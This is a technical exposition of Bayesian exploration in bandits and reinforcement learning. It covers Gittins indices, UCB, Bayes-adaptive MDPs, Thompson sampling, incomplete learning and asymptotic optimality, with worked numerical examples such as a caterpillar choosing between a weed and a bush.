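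The same holds for longer games. In *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices*, Russo (2019) writes the premium as σ times a quantity that depends only on the discount factor and the ratio s²/σ². Edwards cites Yao's proof that making the payoffs less noisy never lowers the index when beliefs about the average are held fixed.

An observer could still see an optimal player favor a noisier arm. Suppose the player starts with almost no information about two arms, tries each four times, and gets the same average from both. The arm with noisier payoffs has the higher premium, because four noisy payoffs leave more doubt about its average. In the two-round game with a flat prior, the premium after n trials is 0.276 × s/√(n(n+1)), which is proportional to the payoffs' standard deviation s. This premium comes from the player's uncertainty about the average. If that uncertainty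 stayed the same but future payoffs were less noisy, the premium would be the same or larger. To tell whether a player favors an arm for its noise or for the uncertainty about its average, an observer would have to vary the noise without changing what the player believes about the average.

### The premium over long horizons

Lattimore (whose model sets s to 1) gives bounds for a player with m rounds left and no discounting. If ν is the player's estimate of an arm's average payoff, the index is

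ν + √(2σ² log β),

where β is at most m/(log m)^(3/2). For long horizons, β stays within a constant factor of this limit, so the bound describes how the premium actually grows. The premium increases with the horizon, but very slowly. It is at most about 2.8σ with a thousand rounds left and 4.4σ with a million.

Lattimore's lower bound also includes mσ². When the uncertainty is so small compared with the noise that m more payoffs would hardly reduce it, the bound no longer guarantees a premium that grows in this way, because the horizon matters only to the extent that the player can learn within it.

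Russo gives a similar result for discounting. As γ approaches 1, the index of an arm with Gaussian payoffs approaches

μ + Φ⁻¹(γ) × σ,

with an error that shrinks to zero. The factor Φ⁻¹(γ) is the number of standard deviations above its mean that a normal variable stays below with probability γ. It is 1.28 for γ = 0.9, 2.33 for γ = 0.99 and 3.09 for γ = 0.999. A very patient player therefore values an arm at a level that, by its own beliefs, the true average exceeds with a probability of only 1 − γ. This is an upper confidence bound, the kind of score that UCB rules use.

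The proof bounds the index using two simpler players. One learns the arm's average exactly from a single play, so its index is at least as high as the true one. The other plays the arm for a fixed trial period and then decides for good whether to keep playing it, so its index is at most as high. Russo makes the trial length grow with the square of log(1/(1−γ)). If the noise variance equals the variance of the player's beliefs, the trial lasts 22 rounds at γ = 0.99, out of an effective horizon of 100, and 85 rounds at γ = 0.9999, out of 10,000. As γ approaches 1, the trial takes up a smaller share of the horizon but reveals the average more precisely, so the two indices converge. Outcome noise drops out of the formula because a sufficiently patient player can average it out.

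The approximation can be poor for ordinary discount factors. At γ = 0.99, even a player who learned the average from one play would have a premium of only about 1.72σ, while the formula gives 2.33σ. An observer who judged play by the formula would therefore accept too much exploration as optimal.

### Where the UCB score and the index part

In its standard form, the UCB score keeps no account of how many rounds remain. *Bayesian adaptive bandit-based designs using the Gittins index for multi-armed trials* (2017) gives it for normal payoffs as the arm's observed average plus

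s × √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of the current round and n is how often the player has tried the arm. Suppose a game has 1,000 rounds, the noise s is 1, and a player who began with a flat prior has tried an arm four times.

| Current round | Rounds left | UCB margin | Gittins premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 901 | 1.52 | at most 1.40 |
| 999 | 2 | 1.86 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.86 | 0 |

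The two may be similar early in the game, but they differ more as the end nears. In the last round, a UCB rule could choose this arm over one whose average reward, across thousands of tries in an earlier game, was 1.8 higher.

A rule that measures uncertainty with a Bayesian posterior can still differ from optimal play. *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation* (Kaufmann, 2016) studies Bayes-UCB, which scores each arm by a high quantile of the player's beliefs about its average. The quantile rises toward 100 percent as the game goes on. Kaufmann proves that a slight variant of this rule is asymptotically optimal, meaning that over a long run it tries inferior arms as rarely as any consistently good rule can. Its last choices may still not be optimal for a player who knows when the game ends.

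The two scores also respond differently to noise. If the player's beliefs have a standard deviation of 1, a Bayesian UCB score adds the same multiple of that standard deviation whether the noise s is 0 or 10, but the two-round premium is about ten times smaller when s is 10. Russo warns that UCB rules can waste effort on exploration when payoffs are noisy relative to the time available.

Kaufmann uses approximations of the finite-horizon Gittins index to justify improved UCB rules, which use a lower confidence level for an arm the more often the player has tried it.

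### A known last round

The index theorem requires an infinite horizon and constant discounting. In a game with a known last round, the index still gives the optimal choice between one uncertain arm and a fixed payment, so the values above for two to ten rounds are exact. With two uncertain arms, the arm with the highest index can be the wrong choice.

Lattimore shows this with a two-round game. Both arms have Gaussian payoffs with noise variance 1. The player's belief about arm 1 has mean 0 and variance 1, and its belief about arm 2 has mean ν₂ and variance 1/2. Arm 2 is less uncertain, so the question is how much higher its mean must be before the player should start with it.

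The index of arm 1 is 0.195 and that of arm 2 is ν₂ + 0.113, so the index rule starts with arm 2 once ν₂ exceeds about 0.082. But calculating the full value of both plans shows that starting with arm 2 is optimal only once ν₂ exceeds about 0.116. The index rule therefore starts with the wrong arm when ν₂ is between about 0.082 and 0.116.

This happens because an arm's index now falls while the player is not using it. Only one round remains after the first, so whichever arm the player leaves for later loses its whole premium, which is 0.195 for arm 1 and 0.113 for arm 2. Delay therefore lowers the more uncertain arm's index by more, and the separate indices don't take this into account. Villar and colleagues treat the finite-horizon problem as a "restless" bandit, in which arms change even when nobody plays them.

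The optimal player here explores more than the index rule does. At ν₂ = 0.10, it starts with arm 1, whose expected payoff is lower by 0.10, although the two premiums differ by only 0.082. An observer who assumed the index rule was exactly optimal would wrongly conclude that this player put extra weight on uncertainty.

The mistake loses only 0.017 at that point, since starting with arm 1 is worth 0.335 over the two rounds and starting with arm 2 is worth 0.318. The loss is largest just above ν₂ = 0.082, at about 0.035, and falls to zero at ν₂ = 0.116. Outside that narrow range, the index rule makes the right first choice in this example.

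In simulations with two arms and short horizons, Lattimore found the behavior of the index rule and the fully optimal player "almost indistinguishable". The simulations don't measure the gap with many arms or long horizons, where the optimal plan is much harder to calculate. For long games, Lattimore instead compares the rule with a player who knows the best arm from the start. With a flat prior, Lattimore proves, the rule's expected shortfall grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, as it does for UCB.

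## What changes when actions alter the world as well as beliefs?

The Gittins index lets a player evaluate each arm by itself. This works only if playing one arm doesn't change the other arms' future rewards or what the player knows about them. Scully and Terenin call the optimality theorem "rather fragile". They note that the index is still a good guide in many problems that break the theorem's conditions, but it is no longer guaranteed to be optimal.

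### An action that pays nothing

Suppose one of two levers gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 and the other never gives a reward. The agent thinks each is equally likely to be the good one. It can also read a label that identifies the good lever, but reading it takes a round and gives no reward.

An agent that reads the label first earns 0.5 on average in every later round, while one that only pulls levers earns 0.25 on average in the first round. If the pull succeeds, the agent has found the good lever. If it fails, the chance that this lever is the good one drops from 1/2 to 1/3, so the agent tries the other one next.

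| Rounds in the game | Read the label first | Only pull levers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 4.50 | 4.27 |

With four or more rounds, the best plan starts with reading the label, which yields no reward. An index rule would never choose this action, because the label, treated as an arm, has an index of 0, while each lever's index is at least 0.25. The agent already knows that reading yields 0, so the whole value of reading comes from what the agent learns about the levers.

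*Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (2014) has a larger version, in which one of K options gives a reward of 1 and a separate action reveals which one. UCB rules never pick the revealing action, because they consider only actions that might turn out to be the best. They try the options one at a time, which with ten options wastes 4.5 rounds on average, while the revealing action uses one round. *Optimistic Information Directed Sampling* (2024) has a variant in which the revealing action has the lowest expected reward, and the optimal agent still takes it exactly once.

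The same problem arises whenever the agent's beliefs about arms are correlated, so that a good result on one arm raises the agent's estimate of another. *On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy* (2016) notes that no index rule is optimal for all such problems.

### When it costs something to move

The theorem also fails if switching arms costs money. In the two-round game with the fixed payment of 0.55, trying the unknown machine first was worth 1.108, against 1.10 for taking the payment twice. If switching to the payment after a failure cost 0.02, trying the machine first would be worth only 1.098, so the agent should take the payment twice.

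With several arms, the value of trying one depends on the agent's current position and the cost of reaching the others. *A more general Pandora's rule?* (2015) reports that Banks and Sundaram (1994), in *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index*, showed that the Gittins index cannot be extended to this case. *A Faster Index Algorithm and a Computational Study for Bandits* calls the problem intractable and uses an index that only partly characterizes the optimal plan.

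A switching cost is a mild case of an action affecting later choices. In a maze, every step changes the agent's position, which determines what it can do and learn next.

### Building the Bayes-adaptive decision process

The usual model for an agent that moves between situations is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, a probability for each next state s′ and reward r given the current state and action, and a discount factor γ. If the agent knows these, it can find the best plan by dynamic programming.

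Now suppose the agent doesn't know which MDP it is in but has a prior p(M) over the possible ones. The Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP) turns this into a planning problem with known probabilities, as follows.

1. Pair the physical state s with the history h, which lists every state, action and reward so far. Arumugam and Singh (2022), in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, use the agent's current beliefs in place of the history, and call the pair a hyperstate.
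2. Use Bayes' rule to get the posterior p(M | h), which is proportional to p(h | M) × p(M).
3. Average the expected reward of each action over the posterior: R(s, h, a) = Σ p(M | h) × R_M(s, a), where the sum runs over the possible MDPs.
4. Average the probabilities of what happens next in the same way: P(s′, r | s, h, a) = Σ p(M | h) × P_M(s′, r | s, a).
5. After each step, extend the history to h′ by adding the action, the reward and the new state.

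The value of the best plan then satisfies the Bellman equation

V(s, h) = max over a of [ R(s, h, a) + γ × Σ P(s′, r | s, h, a) × V(s′, h′) ],

where the sum runs over every next state and reward. The equation says that the value of a situation is the best available sum of reward now and discounted value later.

The unknown machine is a case with a single physical state. Two counts replace the history, i successes and j failures, and the estimated success rate is p = (i+1)/(i+j+2). With a fixed payment of 0.55, the equation becomes

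V(i, j) = max of: 0.55 + γV(i, j), and p × [1 + γV(i+1, j)] + (1 − p) × γV(i, j+1).

The fixed payment leaves the counts as they were. A trial changes one of them.

Arumugam and Singh trace the idea of the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP) to Bellman and Kalaba in 1959. Guez, Silver and Dayan point out in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* that the agent may not know how its environment works but does know how the BAMDP works, since the posterior gives the probability of every observation. An agent that solves the BAMDP is therefore Bayes-optimal for its prior.

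### Why the equation has no term for exploration

The Bellman equation adds up only reward, with no separate bonus for learning. Information affects an action's value through V(s′, h′), because an agent with a more useful history can expect to earn more from the same physical state. The gain from the trial in the two-round game came entirely from this term.

In a footnote to *Better Optimism By Bayes*, Guez, Silver and Dayan (2014) say that a Bayesian planner never labels its actions as exploring or exploiting. An observer adds those labels afterwards, calling actions with more uncertain consequences exploring and those with more certain consequences exploiting.

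The labels are harder to apply in an MDP than in a bandit. A bandit player who accepts a lower expected payoff must be doing it for information, since its choice has no other effect on the future. An agent in an MDP may accept a loss now just to reach a better state, as a commuter pays a fare to get to work, and it would do so even if it knew everything about its environment. To show that an agent accepted a loss for information, an observer would have to compare its choice with what it would have done if it had expected to learn nothing along the way.

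### The caterpillar

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) gives an example small enough to solve by hand. A caterpillar hatches on a weed, where each step spent eating gives a reward of 21. Crawling to a nearby bush takes one step and gives a reward of −5. With probability 0.1 the bush has food worth 150 per step, and otherwise it has none. The caterpillar can find out only by taking a bite. The expected reward from that bite is 15, less than the 21 from a bite of the weed.

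Take γ = 0.95. Staying on the weed for good is worth 21/0.05 = 420. A caterpillar that goes to check will stay if it finds food and otherwise crawl back. At the bush, just before the first bite, this plan is worth

0.1 × 150/0.05 + 0.9 × (0 − 5 × 0.95 + 0.95² × 420) ≈ 637.

From the weed, the trip is worth −5 + 0.95 × 637 ≈ 600, while staying is worth 420, so the caterpillar should go. The trip has a 90% chance of turning out worse than staying, with a value of 351, and a 10% chance of being worth 2,845.

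Lidayan and colleagues compare this with a "certainty-equivalent" agent, which picks the best plan under its current beliefs, assuming they will never change. It values moving permanently to the bush at 280, because it averages the good bush and the empty one into a bush that yields 15 forever. It therefore stays on the weed and never learns what the bush holds. They argue that many common learning algorithms work roughly this way, and so undervalue information unless something else makes them explore.

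Whether checking is worthwhile depends on γ. Setting the two plans equal and multiplying by 1 − γ gives

23.4γ³ − 4.5γ² + 20γ − 26 = 0,

which holds at γ ≈ 0.815. Below that, the caterpillar should stay on the weed. The threshold corresponds to an effective horizon of only about 5.4 steps, since food worth 150 soon makes up for the trip.

The caterpillar needs most of that patience because crawling takes time. If crawling used no energy but still took a step each way, the threshold would fall only to 0.787. If it took no time either, the threshold would be 0.317, and the problem would be a bandit again. In that bandit, the bush would have a Gittins index of 103 at γ = 0.95, so the caterpillar should leave any weed that yields less than that. When crawling takes both time and energy, it should leave only a weed that yields less than about 60. An observer who used the bandit index to predict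 the caterpillar's choices would expect far too much exploration.

### Value of information and value of opportunity

Lidayan and colleagues split the value of a situation into two parts. The value of opportunity, V(s, h₀), is what the agent's physical state would be worth if the agent had learned nothing since the start, where h₀ is the initial history. The value of information is the rest, V(s, h) − V(s, h₀). The table gives both for the caterpillar at γ = 0.95.

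| Situation | Total value | Value of opportunity | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the weed, just hatched | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| On the bush, before the first bite | 637 | 637 | 0 |
| On the bush, after finding food | 3,000 | 637 | 2,363 |
| On the bush, after finding nothing | 394 | 637 | −243 |

Opportunity accounts for the entire total until the first bite. The caterpillar learns nothing from crawling to the bush, although the crawl looks like exploration. The crawl only brings it to a place where a bite will be informative, and that place is worth 37 more than the weed. After the caterpillar finds food, information makes up almost four-fifths of the total.

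Good's theorem that free information can't lower expected reward applies to the average over possible results, so the −243 for one result doesn't contradict it. A caterpillar that finds the bush empty learns that its prospects are worse than it had hoped, but it is still better off knowing, because otherwise it would keep biting an empty bush. The average value of information across the last two rows, weighted by probability, is about 18, which is consistent with the theorem.

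The split also separates useful knowledge from useless knowledge. An agent that watches a television showing random pictures collects a long history, but the value of information is zero if nothing in that history can help the agent earn more. The value of information does rise for an agent that searches part of a maze and finds nothing, because it has less left to search. When an agent walks toward a goal it can already see, only the value of opportunity rises. Lidayan and colleagues use this distinction to analyze extra rewards that designers add to encourage exploration.

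### Why exact solutions are out of reach

The caterpillar's problem is easy because a single bite removes all its uncertainty. Arumugam and Singh use this idea to measure difficulty. Their "information horizon" is the number of steps an agent needs, in the worst case, to remove all its uncertainty. After that, the agent can follow an ordinary plan for a known MDP.

Few problems are so simple. If an agent has four actions and each has two possible results, ten steps allow 8¹⁰ histories, or about a billion. Tracking beliefs instead of histories can still leave a very large number of cases. Suppose a grid has 25 positions and the agent is unsure which of ten worlds it is in. Rounding its probabilities to the nearest tenth gives about 2.3 million combinations of position and belief, and rounding to the nearest hundredth gives more than 100 trillion.

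In *Better Optimism By Bayes*, Guez and colleagues describe a second difficulty. Computing what might happen next requires averaging over the whole posterior, and most realistic models have no formula for that average. Bandits with independent arms are the exception, because the index breaks the problem into smaller ones. Otherwise, planners have to approximate.

### Planning by simulation

Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning (BAMCP), which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2012, approximates the Bellman equation directly by running many simulations before each real action.

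1. It draws one complete world from its current posterior.
2. It simulates a run in that world from the agent's present situation, choosing actions according to the simulated history so far.
3. It records the total discounted reward that followed each action in the run.
4. After many runs, it takes the action with the highest average.

The simulated agent must choose without knowing which world the planner drew, and can change course only in response to what it observes during the run. The averages therefore include the benefit of learning.

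The planner doesn't need to apply Bayes' rule inside the simulations. Runs in which the unknown machine pays on its first trial come mostly from worlds where its success rate is high, so counting the runs that reach each history automatically updates the planner's beliefs.

BAMCP uses an uncertainty bonus only within its search. When it decides which action to simulate next, it adds a margin to actions it has simulated less often, much as a UCB rule does. The bonus affects how BAMCP uses computing time, but the final choice of action depends only on average reward, so the bonus doesn't distort the objective. An observer who found the bonus in the program would have to check whether it affected the choice of what to simulate or the final choice of action.

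Guez and colleagues prove that the method converges to the Bayes-optimal plan as the number of simulations grows. With few simulations, it can err in either direction. If only 20 simulations send the caterpillar to the bush, there is a 12 percent chance that the bush has no food in any of them, and the planner would then keep the caterpillar on the weed. A small number of simulations is most likely to miss rare, large payoffs, which are often what makes exploring worthwhile.

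### Acting on one sampled world

Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling, takes much less computation. The agent draws one world from its posterior, acts as if it were the real one, and later draws again. An uncertain option sometimes looks excellent in the draw, so the agent tries it. As evidence accumulates, the draws become more alike and the agent gradually stops exploring.

Thompson sampling can explore more than is optimal. With one round left, a Bayes-optimal agent takes the fixed payment of 0.55. A Thompson sampler draws a success rate above 0.55 for the unknown machine 45 percent of the time, and then plays the machine even though it has no later round in which to use what it learns. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) makes the same point with a gambler who expects to leave a many-armed machine before he could try every arm. He should settle for a good arm that he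 finds early, but Thompson sampling would keep him searching.

Thompson sampling can also explore too little. Whichever world the agent draws, it acts as if it knows which lever is good, so reading the label is never the best action in that world and the agent never reads it. The tutorial shows this with the revealing action described above.

In an MDP, the agent may also abandon an experiment halfway. Guez and colleagues illustrate this in *Better Optimism By Bayes* with an agent that starts in the middle of a corridor and doesn't know which end has a reward. If the agent samples a new possible world from its beliefs at every step and acts as if it were true, it keeps changing direction at random. When each end is 10 steps away, it takes 100 steps on average to reach either one. The Bayes-optimal agent picks a direction and reaches that end in 10 steps.

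The caterpillar would have the same trouble. At each step on the weed, it has a 10 percent chance of drawing a world with food on the bush and setting out. At the bush, it draws again, and nine times out of ten it crawls back without eating. It would need 110 steps on average to complete its first bite of the bush.

| Rule for the caterpillar at γ = 0.95 | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 600 |
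| Beliefs treated as fixed | 420 |
| Thompson sampling, new draw every 20 steps | 418 |
| Thompson sampling, new draw every step | 377 |

Here both forms of Thompson sampling do slightly or clearly worse than never exploring. Keeping each draw for 20 steps stops the caterpillar from dithering, but it usually puts off checking the bush for 20 steps at a time, and if the bush is empty, it stays there until its next draw.

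How long an agent should keep a draw depends on the problem. In the tutorial's version of the corridor, each episode lasts just long enough to reach an end. An agent that keeps its draw throughout learns where the reward is in the first episode, while an agent that redraws at every step is exponentially unlikely to reach either end. Guez and colleagues used a task with 8,124 real descriptions of mushrooms, in which the reward was 5 for eating an edible mushroom, −15 for eating a poisonous one and 0 for ignoring one. Keeping a draw for longer made the results worse in this task, because the agent reacted more slowly to what it learned.

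BAMCP earned a positive return in the mushroom task even without initial examples. Thompson sampling did worse with the same statistical model. Guez and colleagues suspect that Thompson sampling was too optimistic, which would fit a task where one bad mushroom cancels the gain from three good ones.

### Adding a bonus for the unfamiliar

A third shortcut is to keep beliefs fixed while planning, as the certainty-equivalent agent does, and add an extra reward to make up for the missing value of information. Bayesian Exploration Bonus (BEB) averages the possible worlds into one and adds a bonus that shrinks as the agent repeats an action in a given state. Guez and colleagues note that such planners have guarantees about long-run performance, but their early behavior is very sensitive to the size of the bonus.

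In the caterpillar example, suppose a planner adds a bonus b to the average payoff of 15 for each bite of the bush and treats this bonus as permanent. At γ = 0.95, it sends the caterpillar to check only if b is above 7.4. With b = 5, the caterpillar never checks, although checking is worth 180 more than staying. With b = 20, it checks even at γ = 0.8, where the best plan is to stay.

A bonus of 10 gives the right answer at both discount factors. But suppose the bush gives a reward of either 14 or 16 per bite, with equal probability. The average is still 15 and the bush is just as unfamiliar, so the planner still sends the caterpillar there. Neither reward would make the bush better than the weed, and the trip reduces expected reward by at least 55. A bonus based on familiarity is the same for this bush as for the original one, because it doesn't depend on how the caterpillar could use what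 it learns.

Another family of planners, including SBOSS, samples several worlds and combines their most favorable parts. Guez and colleagues compared BAMCP with SBOSS and BEB on four standard problems. The figures are average total rewards, with each method at its best setting for each problem.

| Problem | BAMCP | SBOSS | BEB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two loops, 9 states | 387.6 | 371.5 | 386.0 |
| 5 × 5 grid with one distant reward | 72.9 | 59.3 | 67.5 |
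| 10 × 10 grid with one distant reward | 32.7 | 21.8 | 10.0 |
| Maze with three flags, 264 states | 965.2 | 671.3 | 184.6 |

BEB performed nearly as well as BAMCP on the two smallest problems, but it needed a different bonus for each of the four problems. More computing time didn't help BEB because it had already solved its simplified problem. SBOSS got worse when it drew more worlds, because a larger set has more favorable parts to combine, which leads to more exploration than the problem warrants. BAMCP improved with more planning time, as its convergence proof suggests.

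## When should a patient agent stop exploring, or never begin?

The untried machine's exploration premium rose from zero with one round left to 0.37 at γ = 0.99. Even a very patient agent shouldn't always explore, though, because a longer horizon only multiplies the gain from a useful discovery. Some trials can't lead to a useful discovery, and others put the agent's whole future at risk.

### Uncertainty that doesn't affect the choice

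Exploring is pointless when no result would change the agent's choice, as with the machine whose success rate was at most 0.5. In a less obvious case, results do change the agent's later choices, but the agent never has to give up reward to get them.

Suppose every machine in a casino is either good, with a success rate of 0.8, or bad, with a rate of 0.2, independently of the others. The agent gives machine A a 50 percent chance of being good and machine B a 60 percent chance, so their expected payoffs are 0.50 and 0.56. Although A is more uncertain, an optimal agent starts with B whatever the discount factor, as Banks and Sundaram (1992) prove in *A Class of Bandit Problems Yielding Myopic Optimal Strategies*. When every machine has one of the same two payoff distributions, a machine's Gittins index and its expected payoff both rise with the probability that it is the better kind, so they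 rank the machines in the same order.

The optimal player here is myopic, meaning it always picks the arm with the highest expected immediate payoff. It still learns from each result, so if B fails on the first try, it lowers its estimate of the chance that B is good to 27 percent and switches to A. But it never accepts a lower expected immediate payoff to gain information, while an agent with a large enough bonus for uncertainty would start with A.

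Myopic play can also be optimal when the arms are not independent. In Feldman's problem, the agent knows two payoff distributions but not which arm has which. Chen, Lin and Zhang (2022), in *A Confirmation of a Conjecture on the Feldman's Two-armed Bandit Problem*, give a necessary and sufficient condition for myopic play to be optimal there. They use it to confirm a conjecture that, when payoffs are binary, myopic play maximizes the probability of reaching any given number of wins.

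### Prospects too poor to test

An agent may also turn down a trial that could change its choice, because a good result is too unlikely. Suppose it has the beliefs of someone who started with a flat prior and saw the unknown machine fail four times. It estimates the success rate at 1/6 and gives the machine a 1.8 percent chance of being better than the fixed payment of 0.55.

One more try would lower immediate expected reward by 0.383. Even if that try revealed the success rate exactly, the knowledge would add only about 0.0014 to expected reward in each later round. At γ = 0.99, the later rounds count as 99 rounds in total, so the knowledge would add 0.137. The agent should therefore take the fixed payment and never try the machine. Even a perfectly revealing try could raise total expected reward only if the effective horizon were more than about 278 rounds.

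Lidayan and colleagues note that Bayes-optimal learners explore only when they expect it to increase their return, so they don't always find the best plan for the world they are in. How poor a prospect must be before it isn't worth exploring depends on the horizon. An agent that doesn't discount and has enough rounds left would test any machine that might be better than the payment, as long as testing was safe.

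### Trials that can end the game

If a trial can do permanent harm, a longer horizon increases both what the agent could gain from learning and what it could lose. Under the flat prior again, suppose the first try of the machine ends the game with probability q, after which the agent receives nothing.

Exploring can earn the agent at most an average of 0.651 per round, which it would get if it learned the success rate immediately. The payment gives 0.55. If q is above 15.5 percent, then (1 − q) × 0.651 is less than 0.55, and the agent should refuse the trial however patient it is. More rounds don't help, because they increase the possible loss in the same proportion as the possible gain.

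Patience makes the agent more cautious if each play of the machine may end the game, even when the machine is already known to pay 1 every time.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Highest acceptable risk per play |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.1% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.83% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.082% |

At γ = 0.999, a one-in-a-thousand risk per play is enough to make a perfect machine worse than a payment of 0.55. Trying an untested machine to see whether it is perfect would then be pointless, although an agent with γ = 0.99 might still try it.

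### Knowledge that arrives anyway

An agent has no reason to give up reward for information it will get anyway. Suppose a screen shows what the unknown machine would have paid out in each round, whether or not anyone played it. In the two-round game, the agent can then take 0.55 in the first round, watch the screen, and choose the better option in the second. Its expected total is about 1.158, compared with 1.108 if it tries the machine itself. The difference is the 0.05 of expected reward that the agent gives up in the first round by trying the machine. An agent that can watch other players use the machine has the same reason to wait.

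An agent can also learn without giving up any expected payoff when every option provides information. In *A Structured Multiarmed Bandit Problem and the Greedy Policy*, Mersereau, Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis study arms whose average payoffs all depend on one unknown number Z. The payoff of arm ℓ is η + uZ plus noise, where the agent knows η and u for each arm. If no arm has u = 0, every payoff provides information about Z, so the agent's estimate converges to the truth under any plan.

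In their simplest example, one arm pays Z on average and the other pays −Z. If the noise is symmetric and the same for both, either arm is equally informative, and the agent should just pick the one with the higher expected payoff. When some arms are more informative than others, it may be worth making a sacrifice early on. But Mersereau and colleagues prove that the myopic choice is optimal once the best arm's lead over the second best, at the current estimate of Z, exceeds

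γ/(1 − γ) × (largest |u|) × (standard deviation of the agent's beliefs about Z).

This threshold is cautious (the first factor is 99 at γ = 0.99), but the agent eventually passes it because the standard deviation shrinks to zero. Both the myopic and the optimal player end up on the best arm with probability 1.

This result can fail if an arm has u = 0. Playing that arm reveals nothing about Z, so an agent that chooses it once has no reason to leave. Mersereau and colleagues show that, with normal distributions, even the optimal player may settle on the u = 0 arm when another arm is better, provided that the u = 0 arm would be the best for some values of Z.

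### Dropping the better arm for good

The fixed payment in the running example is an arm of this kind. With three rounds and a payment of 0.55, the player starts with the unknown machine and switches to the payment after the first failure. If the machine succeeds 70 percent of the time, it is the better option, but the player has a 30 percent chance of dropping it after the first round and a 51 percent chance of having dropped it by the start of the third. The player earns 1.98 on average, while someone who knew the machine's success rate would average 2.10.

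Even in an endless game, a player who discounts future rewards may abandon the better machine for good. At γ = 0.9, the player leaves no later than the first time failures outnumber successes. A machine with a success rate of 0.7 has a 0.3/0.7, or about 43 percent, chance of ever reaching that point. The player then takes 0.55 forever and never learns that it could have had 0.70. At γ = 0.99, the player tolerates more failures but still leaves if the first three tries all fail, which happens 2.7 percent of the time.

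Economists call this incomplete learning. Rothschild (1974) showed it in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* for a seller who doesn't know how well each of a few possible prices would sell. His proof covers two arms with binary payoffs. In *Denumerable-Armed Bandits*, Banks and Sundaram (1992) allow any number of independent arms and general payoff distributions, but each arm must be one of a finite number of types. With constant discounting over an infinite horizon, they show that whichever arm an optimal player is using has a positive probability of remaining optimal forever. While the player keeps using that arm, they don't test the others, even though one of them may be better. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, gave a short proof for discounted bandits that generalizes both results.

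The same thing can happen outside bandit problems. In *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, Easley and Kiefer (1988) find that under general conditions a discounting agent's beliefs settle in the long run, but not necessarily on the truth. Learning everything is optimal only in some cases.

The result depends on discounting. Jacko calls it a myth that the Gittins index rule always leads to incomplete learning, and cites Kelly's 1981 proof that the undiscounted version learns completely. In the example above, a 43 percent chance of losing 0.15 in every round would give an undiscounted player an expected loss proportional to the length of the game. Lattimore's logarithmic bound for the undiscounted index rule with Gaussian payoffs rules out such a loss.

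When early bad luck makes a good but unfamiliar machine look bad, the mistake lasts because the player stops collecting the evidence that would correct it. The opposite mistake doesn't last, since a player who overrates a machine after early good luck keeps using it and the results correct the estimate. *Two-Armed Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information* (2015) shows that, under the conditions of its model with one risky arm, the agent's beliefs converge to the truth only if it spends an unlimited amount of time on that arm.

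The player can leave without believing that the machine is worse. After one failure under the flat prior, there is still a 20 percent chance that the machine's success rate is above 0.55. At γ = 0.9, that chance is too small to justify another try, which would pay only 1/3 on average. An expected-value maximizer would therefore give up a promising machine after one bad result, though an observer might suspect that it dislikes uncertainty.

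### Good on average or good everywhere

A Bayes-optimal plan is the best on average, but it can do badly in particular cases. In some of the scenarios Jacko compares, other designs produce more successes. *Suboptimal Performance of the Bayes Optimal Algorithm in Frequentist Best Arm Identification* (2022) reports a similar problem when the aim is only to name the best arm at the end of an experiment. The Bayes-optimal method falls short if the standard is performance in every possible case, again because an arm with unlucky early results gets fewer later samples.

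A designer might therefore go further and require the agent to eventually act optimally in whatever world it finds itself. Cohen, Catt and Hutter examine this requirement in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), for all environments whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, with rewards between 0 and 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in each of these environments, the gap between its expected future reward and the best achievable from its current position shrinks to zero with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap's average over time shrinks to zero.

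The demand is weaker than it sounds because it applies only from the agent's current position. An agent that has fallen into a trap still counts as optimal if it could do no better from inside the trap.

The Bayes-optimal player at γ = 0.9 fails even this test, since the gap between 0.55 and 0.70 never closes once it has dropped the good machine. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which stopping is clearly sensible. One action always pays 1/2. The other pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a 50 percent chance that this step never comes and a 25 percent chance that the second action pays from the start. With γ = 0.9, trying it once at the start raises expected reward per discounted round from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever pay is 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent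 should take the 1/2 from then on. An asymptotically optimal agent can't stop trying the second action for good, because in one of the possible environments that action starts to pay just after the agent gives up.

### Why the stronger demand is dangerous

Cohen and colleagues show that an asymptotically optimal agent must try everything, again and again. The argument for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent is as follows.

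1. Suppose that a certain situation keeps coming up, and the agent carries out some plan in it only a finite number of times, say ten.
2. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the agent carries out the plan an eleventh time, and then gives the maximum reward forever.
3. The agent sees the same things in both environments, so it behaves the same way in both and never makes the eleventh attempt.
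4. In the second environment it therefore passes up the maximum reward forever, which contradicts the demand.

Suppose that each attempt at one of these plans has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent. After n separate attempts, the chance of survival is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. This goes to zero as the attempts continue, and with ε = 0.01 it is under 1 percent after 500 attempts. The agent can avoid this only if it runs out of opportunities to try such plans. Cohen and colleagues conclude that, with probability 1, the agent is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it can no longer bring about its own destruction.

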